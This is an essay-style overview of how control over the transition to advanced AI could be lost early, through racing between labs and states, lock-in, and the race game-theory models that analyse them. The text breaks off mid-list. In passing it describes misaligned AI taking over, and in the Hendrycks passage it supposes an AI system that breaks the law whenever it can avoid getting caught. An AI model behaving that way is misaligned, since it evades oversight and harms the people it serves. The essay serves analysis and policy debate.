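# How humanity could lose control of the transition to advanced AI before the alignment problem is reached

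## What it means to lose the transition early

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI goes from a tool that people direct to systems that match or exceed people at most important work. It has no official start, and nobody knows how long it will last. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the length of the later part, from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it clearly outperforms the most brilliant people in 90% of fields. The essay gives a 50% chance that this part lasts less than four years and a 25% chance that it lasts less than one. AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work is usually called superintelligence.

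Much of the worry about the transition concerns the alignment problem, the technical problem of making a very capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* centres on it. The problem is hard, and it may well decide how the transition turns out. But a solution only helps if developers have time to apply it and if the rest of the world could accept what they intend. Either condition could fail, perhaps years before anyone builds a system capable enough for the alignment problem to become serious.

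Arguments about how that might happen often use the terms compute, weights and open weights. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download those numbers, and the developer cannot recall them.

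Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces the next, more capable AI systems. It can happen gradually. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an older essay on the same blog, describes a version in which early systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do the vast majority of it, so the last stages go by much faster than the first ones would suggest. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Normally the next parliament can repeal a bad law, but under lock-in the same law might outlast everyone who voted for it.

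### Two senses of losing control

People usually picture losing control of AI as a machine that stops obeying. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions and finds that they often describe something similar, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system or the system actively undermines it. The same literature often doesn't define control itself. The paper starts with people and defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals". Controlling one process is not enough to be in control in this sense, since a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

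Control in this sense requires four things. People or institutions must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the parts of the operation must work toward roughly the same goals. AI can break any of these without taking control itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges lose control of their cases even though no AI has gained the power to decide them.

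Losing control of an AI system is different from losing control of the transition, and either can happen without the other. A company might lose control of an AI agent that does some damage before engineers shut it down, and everyone might learn from the episode. Humans would still control the transition. But they could lose control of it even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants, because two rival states might fear each other too much to slow down. Chin and colleagues also insist that control always belongs to someone. For example, a dictator with obedient AI controls the transition, even though the dictator's subjects have lost control of it.

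Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly, which is a strength but also something of a problem. By their account, it has existed for a long time, with AI far below superintelligence. Their examples range from autonomous weapons killing combatants to an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy, which nobody thinks endangered humanity's future. The losses that matter here differ in their scale and in whether anyone can reverse them. Chin and colleagues point to earlier work by Stix and others that sorts cases in much the same way, by severity and persistence.

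### The point of no return

If people can lose the transition while no machine is in charge, then the day a machine takes charge is the wrong day to plan around. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, made this argument in a short, influential post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). People planning their careers kept asking him when AI would take over. He thought they should ask about the point of no return, meaning the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can competently do all the tasks people do), and years before AI has any political power.

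In one of his three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still has it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system would be strong enough to oppose the ones they release. He says "it's already game over" at this point, even though conquering the world might take years more.

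In another scenario, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and there is so much money in AI that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to beat. The people who saw the danger wish they had built a political movement earlier, when that opposition was weaker.

In the last example, which barely requires capable AI, persuasion tools have wrecked public reasoning, every question has become tribal, and there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo added that the community of people worried about AI might also have fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth.

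The examples differ in how much they depend on the alignment problem. The contained agent example depends mostly on it, since a known method of alignment that rivals could copy would completely change the situation. In the example of ruined public debate, somebody could solve the alignment problem completely and still find that nobody with power was listening. All three examples are sketches, and the post doesn't assign them probabilities. They show only that the two dates could differ.

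The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, had made the same point about existential risks in general, meaning risks of extinction or irreversible collapse. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive long after the emissions that cause them, so the time that matters is when people can still act.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover would come in eight years and the point of no return in three. Someone proposes a five-year programme, such as a doctorate in AI safety or an inspection scheme for chip factories that takes five years to set up. It would finish three years before the takeover but two years after the point of no return, too late to be of any use. A cruder scheme that takes two years would be much more useful because it would finish in time. In a later edit, Kokotajlo noted that a real decision about graduate school should also account for nuclear war and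 pandemics, which could create their own points of no return.

In the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one reader objected to putting a date on the point of no return, because such a point only makes sense relative to some means of intervening. The moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on which net is available, since a strong net can catch a ball that would tear through a weak one. It would therefore be odd to use that moment to decide how strong a net to get. The reader also doubted that influence over something as complex as AI development would ever run out at one identifiable moment. On this view, someone pessimistic about alignment should think that much of that influence is already gone, with some lost when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set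 aside his other work to focus on the problem.

Kokotajlo conceded most of this. He had already written in the original post that influence "might not disappear all on one day", that the loss might stretch over several years, and that it might have begun years ago. In reply to the critic, he agreed that the point of no return is relative to a "we", some group with a certain amount of influence now, and he measured the loss from that amount. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, it reaches the point of no return when it loses most of what is left. He also offered to label the single date a toy model if he revised the post. The critic was not quite satisfied, because the post treats gradual loss as an afterthought, while the critic thinks the loss really is gradual and a single date only approximates it.

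The critic seems right about that, but most of the practical advice still holds. Suppose influence shrinks steadily by 30% a year, with no sudden drop. About half of today's influence would then remain when two-year work pays off, and about a sixth when five-year work does. The five-year programme would still be worth something, but it would have to be roughly three times as good as the two-year one to break even. This assumes that influence is falling. It could rise for a while if people come to understand the systems better, or if an alarming accident gives governments a reason to act.

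*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) replaces the single date with a spread of decisions over time, which vary in how much they affect how AI turns out and how easy they are to influence. These decisions might suddenly stop mattering, which would be a sharp point of no return. The important ones might also come in several clumps, dwindle slowly, or lie mostly in the past already, and the pattern might be different for people in government than for people inside AI companies. This picture is more accurate, as I suspect most of the disputants would agree, but it is much harder to plan with.

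A separate worry is that "no return" may be too strong a phrase. A reader pointed out to Gabriel Alfour, who has also written about points of no return, that political will comes and goes. Its absence today therefore proves little about whether it will exist later. Alfour answered that the phrase should cover only cases with no way back, where everything has become so captive that no independent will to govern remains. That standard is clear but difficult to apply at the time, since a government that has given up for good may look much like one that is merely distracted.

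### How varied the candidates are

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in the online forums where much of this debate takes place, wrote the first version of *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019) in a couple of hours. Kokotajlo later joined as co-author to keep it up to date. Dai hoped that if nothing on the list happened, humanity would have mostly eliminated AI as an existential risk, at least as far as anyone could tell.

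Many entries on Kokotajlo's list are technical faults, such as a programmer accidentally putting a minus sign in front of an AI's goal. But the list begins with too little time or money for safety, for example because of a race, followed by the poor global coordination that leads to it. It also includes premature lock-in of values, a gradual loss of influence by people who can no longer compete, and compute becoming too cheap. Entries added later include power concentrating among the humans who oversee AI, a religious or ideological group imposing its values on everyone else, and narrow AI that makes weapons of mass destruction much cheaper to build. By August 2021 the list had about thirty entries, many of them causes or special cases of others. Kokotajlo admitted that he never wrote the thorough encyclopedia he had imagined, and wondered whether a gigantic Venn diagram would serve better.

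A second list, in Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, has nearly fifty things that might change the world before AGI arrives. Entries only had to be plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or policy, and Kokotajlo called the result "a brainstorm, not a taxonomy". They include a large war, the rise of a world government, a Snowden-style leak from a leading AI project, and espionage good enough that no project can keep a lead. The list also includes software that writes code, which is now in daily use.

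Many of the entries could help or harm. Better surveillance would help governments police dangerous technology, but it would also make totalitarianism easier. Chip-making was already concentrated in a handful of locations by 2020, so one country, or a few together, could restrict AI research by controlling the hardware, and whether that would be good or bad depends on which countries had control.

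One commenter on *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* disputed the premise, expecting by default that the world would look much the same when AGI arrived, at least in the ways that matter for strategy. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident. Five years later, *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, addressed the same disagreement. It describes a path like the one the commenter expected as a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement. On that path, it makes little sense to prepare for anything else first. Forethought thinks it more likely that earlier changes, in the economy or in how people find information and make decisions, will alter who holds power and what tools they have before the hardest problems arrive. Its main reasons are that technology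 seldom advances in large jumps and that existing AI already seems close to being able to cause such changes. Neither reason is decisive, and Forethought doesn't say that betting on the silent path is clearly wrong.

There are many ways to lose the transition early, and people disagree about which to fear most. Some think the race itself is the danger, because each developer or state gains by being first and so is under pressure to spend less on safety. Others would accept that risk because they think it far worse to fall behind a rival who would misuse the lead. Another fear is that people will take irreversible steps, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model, before they understand the consequences. A related fear is that the world may be losing, or may never have had, an off switch, meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt dangerous AI everywhere it matters.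 Others expect a small group to use obedient AI to seize power and keep it. People could also lose power without anyone seizing it, through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state until human wishes have little influence. Some researchers regard all of these as secondary and expect the alignment problem itself to determine how the transition ends.

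## The case that racing removes the chance to be careful

On one view, humanity's loss of control would begin with competition between developers. Safety work takes time, and a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has little time to spare. Its engineers might know which tests a new model needs and still skip them. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers into malicious use, races, accidents inside organisations and rogue AI. They judged that failing to stop races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

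Racing can stop a developer from being careful even if it takes the danger seriously and wants to go slowly. It has to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower it, but slowly enough that its own AI doesn't cause a disaster. Much of what it ought to do would slow it down and earn no money. For example, a model can be safe enough to sell long before anyone has good evidence of how it would behave if it had a chance to seize power, and customers won't pay for that evidence. The developer could merge with its closest rival so that both can slow down, but antitrust law might forbid the deal. Even if a safe system took only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, every serious competitor would have to make that extra effort.

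### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this worry. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score in the race is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's precautions affect the outcome, because no other team gets to build one. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

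A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader picks a safety level s. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets the value of a rival's success times the chance of that success, which is s(1 − e). To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − d, and its expected payoff is then about s − d. Cutting pays if

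s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most d/e, or total safety if d/e is more than 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would have a reason to lower its own safety and overtake it.

Take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader tries a safety level of 0.6, the second team can expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from dropping its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning. It would rather win. The leader therefore has to come down, and the temptation disappears only when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, where losing and undercutting are both worth 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 60%. The same calculation for other leads and levels of enmity gives these risks:

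| Leader's lead (d) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The more capable team wins in every cell of this table, so racing makes the first AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. The leader gives up safety only to protect a position it already had.

Enmity depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how much a government hates its rival. Suppose a government values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and human extinction at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0, the rival's win is worth 0.9, so e is only 0.1 and even a small lead is enough for total safety. A government has high enmity if it thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction, or if it expects an AI disaster to be fairly mild.

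Governments at war may well think of defeat that way. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate a 10% chance of human extinction if they use a new AI weapon and a 99% chance of losing a war without it. If the weapon would prevent defeat, the gamble looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks defeat is at least about a tenth as bad as extinction. But the enemy can make the same calculation. If both sides use such weapons and the risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 19%, and one side still loses unless the war ends in a draw.

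### More teams, and what they know about each other

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to be large too, and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. They compared races in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or none.

With μ = 2, maximum enmity and two teams, their formulas give no risk when no capabilities are known, 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. More teams and more information both usually make the race more dangerous. A team has a strong reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is right behind it, but with no information it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

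There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Such ignorance is much less plausible now that companies sell competing models that anyone can compare.

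### Luck, shared safety and cheaper safety

The model gives a strange result when the teams are exactly level (d = 0). The leader then takes no safety precautions, however small the enmity, as long as it isn't zero, so even two teams that barely mind each other's success would race to certain disaster. This happens because in the model the smallest cut in safety guarantees a win between level teams, while in real research such a small cut wouldn't decide the race.

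Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is, which they write as m. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and this e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 98% of the time at m = 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

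Luck generally makes racing less dangerous, because cutting corners does less to improve a competitor's chance of winning. It also affects whether public information adds to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In other races, public information helps, because states often find that they are far apart and compete less. The paper cites Albert Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

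When a race is nearly tied, the leader has reason to hide how close its rival is, but when one side is far ahead, everyone might be safer knowing the size of the gap. It is hard to say whether the race to build advanced AI is decisive, meaning that the outcome depends more on effort than on luck. Races to build a new version of an existing technology tend to be decisive because people know how effort turns into results, whereas a search for an unknown breakthrough depends more on luck.

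A large lead does not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, found that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from deploying unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a bigger gap increases the danger when enmity is high. The 2013 model cannot produce this result because it assumes a bigger lead always gives the leader more room to be careful.

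Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race gets more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, because safety becomes a public good and each state leaves more of it to the other. A safety method that one side has already developed can still protect everyone, so this finding is not a reason to keep finished methods secret.

Cheaper or faster safety work should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

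Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither firm can gain by changing course alone. When the risk is low, the firms race and can't sustain pacing (deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance). At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable. At high risk, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. The low-risk result is uncomfortable because even a small monthly chance of disaster adds up if the race never ends.

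Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up gives up less growth. But when the danger grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms' maximum pace. In one example, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. Slowing down would cost the firm only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but that is enough to make it race, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

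A firm has more to gain from breaking an agreement when it can hide its progress. If it can develop models internally for months before anyone notices, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### How much time a race might cost

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time racing removes between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of compute that labs spend on making models more capable would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every lab to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, while leaving them free to race, would lower it only to about 54%.

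In this model, more money for safety is a poor substitute for more time. One lab acting alone can't create much time, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Adding labs makes each of them race harder. Most of the difference in risk comes from the prize for arriving first, although its share depends on the order in which one removes the causes. Ideal open source, in which every lab published its capability findings immediately, would end the contest because nobody could pull ahead. But real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

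These figures illustrate an argument and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no contest, however strong, could make the model's labs race at the assumed speed.

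A 69-month transition would also require what most people would call a halt to capability research, which is more drastic than the phrase "common rule" suggests. Gan's formula implies that labs would use roughly 0.06% of their compute for it. The share has to be this small because compute in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months.

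Extra time also has to be useful. Slowing down helps in Gan's model because safety knowledge builds up each month and protects against every later system. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, it could add danger, since people would spend more time exposed to systems that might already be dangerous. Anyone who argues for slowing down should therefore be able to say what safety researchers would do with the extra months. I think this is the part of the case its supporters most often leave vague.

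### When rushing hurts the one who rushes

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalises the arms race between states this way. States care about their capability relative to their rivals, and defeat looks more immediate than misalignment, so each state cuts safety to the minimum. Neither side can rely much on the other's promise to slow down unless somebody can enforce it.

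But the game might be different if disaster is bad enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. A pausing state that wins has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe, where C can be greater than 1.

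Take two equally capable states, a winner that gets everything and a moderate amount of luck (0.2 on their scale). The payoff formula of Roussel and colleagues then gives one state the following expected values:

| What the two states do | Catastrophe costs 0.5 | Catastrophe costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 |
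| It pauses, the rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 |

With the lower cost this is a prisoner's dilemma, since each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the higher cost, a state that races while its rival pauses does worse than if it had paused too, because the added risk of catastrophe outweighs its better chance of winning. Game theorists call this a trust game. Each state wants to pause if it is confident that the other will, and races only out of fear that the other won't. If the cost rises above about 2.2, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

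The two states need some way to punish cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust game they mainly need to check on each other, which may be much easier. Roussel and colleagues also describe a lopsided case, in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause safely but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The boundaries between these games depend heavily on the assumptions. If luck matters half as much, the harm from a catastrophe has to be about 1.6 before the states are in a trust game at all, and almost 9 before pausing is best whatever the other state does. Each government also acts on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be, whether or not it is right, so one sceptical government can start a race that the other doesn't want. Suppose one government puts the harm at 1.5 and the other puts it at 0.5. The second government races. The first knows this and races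 too, because its payoff is 0.20 if it races and 0.17 if it pauses.

### Competition as selection

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how competition could produce careless developers and badly behaved AI without anyone choosing either. They borrow the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI seems to meet all three, because developers build different systems, base new models on the most successful old ones, and copy their rivals' best ideas.

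For example, an AI system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that breaks it when it can avoid getting caught. If the second system earns more money and fines are rare, it will spread, even if most developers would have preferred the first. Companies face the same pressure, so a careful company might keep its principles but become too small to have much influence.

Hendrycks and colleagues support this with examples of industrial disasters. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing hurried out an updated aircraft with poor testing and pilot training to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak there killed thousands.

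These cases show that commercial pressure can make products less safe even in industries with experienced engineers. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody keeps a record of rushed products that turned out fine. Courts also punished Ford afterwards, which made carelessness more expensive for the next company. Competition favours whatever customers, courts and regulators reward, which can include safety. But the punishment came after people had been harmed, and the worry about advanced AI is that the first serious accident could leave nobody able to learn from it.

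Who suffers from an accident strongly affects whether competition can favour caution. *To regulate or not* (2019) used an evolutionary model in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains and hurts nobody else. When that setback is likely enough, recklessness becomes a losing strategy and selection can favour caution. Selection can't do this if a disaster destroys the careful and the careless alike, because the careless keep the whole benefit of their speed for as long as everyone survives.

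### Where the models fail

In nearly all of these models, the race ends when someone finishes first and takes the prize. This makes sense if the winner gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If second place is almost as good, enmity is low and most of the pressure disappears. Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which would create another chance of disaster that their model leaves out.

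The models also simplify the players. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor, although a government facing an election in two years may care little about the long-term national interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical racers and a fixed rate of learning about safety, so its basic version can't describe a country that decides to invest more in safety than its rival.

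Another assumption in the 2013 model is that every precaution slows a team down. Some safety work instead helps a team compete, because an AI system that reliably follows instructions is a better product. Competition might therefore lead teams to do plenty of work on everyday reliability but too little of the safety work that matters only if a system becomes very powerful.

The models' results are still similar in many ways. In most of them, close races with hostile rivals and a large prize are dangerous, and in Armstrong's and Gan's, extra rivals generally add to the danger. This agreement is some reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the later models borrow heavily from the earlier ones. We can't use any of them to determine whether the actual risk is 5% or 60%.

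### The triple risk

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China brings three dangers: a country could race and lose, the race could start a war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they build.

They argue that a race takes away the chance to be careful in several ways. It shortens the time for work on the alignment problem and pulls money and people away from it. It makes cooperation on safety research harder. It encourages secrecy, so the public can't properly debate risks it doesn't know about. Even governments that mean well will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

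War could come sooner than any loss of control. Neither side can count an opponent's AI capability the way it counts missiles, so both might expect to win a confrontation. A government that saw its rival's AI improving quickly might attack before the rival's lead became permanent. Competition could also push militaries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving people less time to catch a mistake.

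Rendall and colleagues don't treat such a war as likely. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think that could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Leaders' disbelief makes war less likely for now, but it also makes them slower to notice the danger of losing control.

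They reject the argument that America should race to gain a lead and then use it to work on safety. That plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first, and that a government that had just won the race would choose to slow down. They would rather have countries share safety methods freely, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

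Their most contested claim is that China isn't clearly racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd during such a race. In their view, the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a government racing in secret would also look calm in public. But even a mistaken belief could do much of the damage, because if American leaders speed up because they think China is racing, China may decide it has to race too.

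## The case that falling behind is the greater loss

Many people who want their country to race accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. If a careless or authoritarian rival builds superintelligence first, everyone else may have no further say in how the transition goes, however careful they were.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*. In the race to AGI, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He assumes that somebody will build superintelligence, because the rewards are too great for every capable state to abstain. The first to build it may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Only a country with a comfortable lead can pause to make its systems safe without being overtaken.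 So if a careful country slows down alone, superintelligence still arrives, but someone else decides how to build and use it.

Aschenbrenner illustrated a decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 or 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thought this advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

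Aschenbrenner particularly feared a Chinese victory because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them, but obedient robots would not. He said he believed in freedom "because I don't know what the right values are", and a permanent dictatorship would end the chance to find out.

### Who has made the argument

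The venture capital firm a16z called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

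In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the industry's safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

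Some people who hold this view also have money at stake. By 2025, Aschenbrenner controlled more than $1.5 billion in investments through a hedge fund named after his essay (Fortune, 2026), and he was talking privately with policymakers and technology executives.

Some people who talk about winning against China want to build superintelligence first, while others want a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman judged in 2024 that most American politicians wanted the general lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

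### Whether a rival would build it anyway

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that a full Chinese effort would begin "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He thought China could then catch up by outbuilding America and stealing its algorithms. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He advised planning as though the effort would come.

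In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that no country is certain to race regardless of what the others do. They saw few signs of a real race in 2025. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models with open weights. Like Rendall and colleagues, they think that if the United States raced to build AGI, it could lead China to do the same.

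That evidence may not hold for long, and the critics' case is weaker over the long term. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so somebody may well build it sooner or later. But the case for a sprint needs the stronger claim that a rival will build it within a few years if America doesn't, and nobody has established that.

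### Whether the first builder would dominate

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. America might win an all-out war with China today, but it won't risk losing a major city to do so. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

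Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the lead would be large enough for one state to dominate another. If AI capability rose through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's weights. On a five-level scale of computer security, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and only level five would keep out the most determined states. Aschenbrenner agreed that weights could be stolen, which is why he wanted much stricter security at the laboratories.

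Very fast recursive self-improvement, often called an intelligence explosion, could turn a small lead into a large one. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a rival six months behind would be five years behind at today's pace. But people would have much less time to notice and correct mistakes. If they lost control of the leading system, no country would hold the decisive advantage.

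Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rightly call these doubts inconclusive. Even a one-in-five chance that the winner would dominate it permanently gives a government good reason to worry.

### Spending the lead on safety

The most attractive part of Aschenbrenner's case is the idea that a country can move fast now to build a lead, then use that lead to be careful later. He wrote that a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety", while one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

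There is also a reason to save the lead for a later slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He still worries about leaving AI to authoritarian powers, and wants a coordinated slowdown that preserves America's lead.

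Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government in the lead would choose to slow down. Trump's answer supports them, because he gave America's lead over China as his reason for not slowing down and said he wanted "to keep it that way". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous, and that those tests are of little use to a developer that can't stop when its system fails them.

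They also doubt that a pause for alignment research would buy enough safety, because they count five distinct catastrophic risks:

- a misaligned AI could take over;
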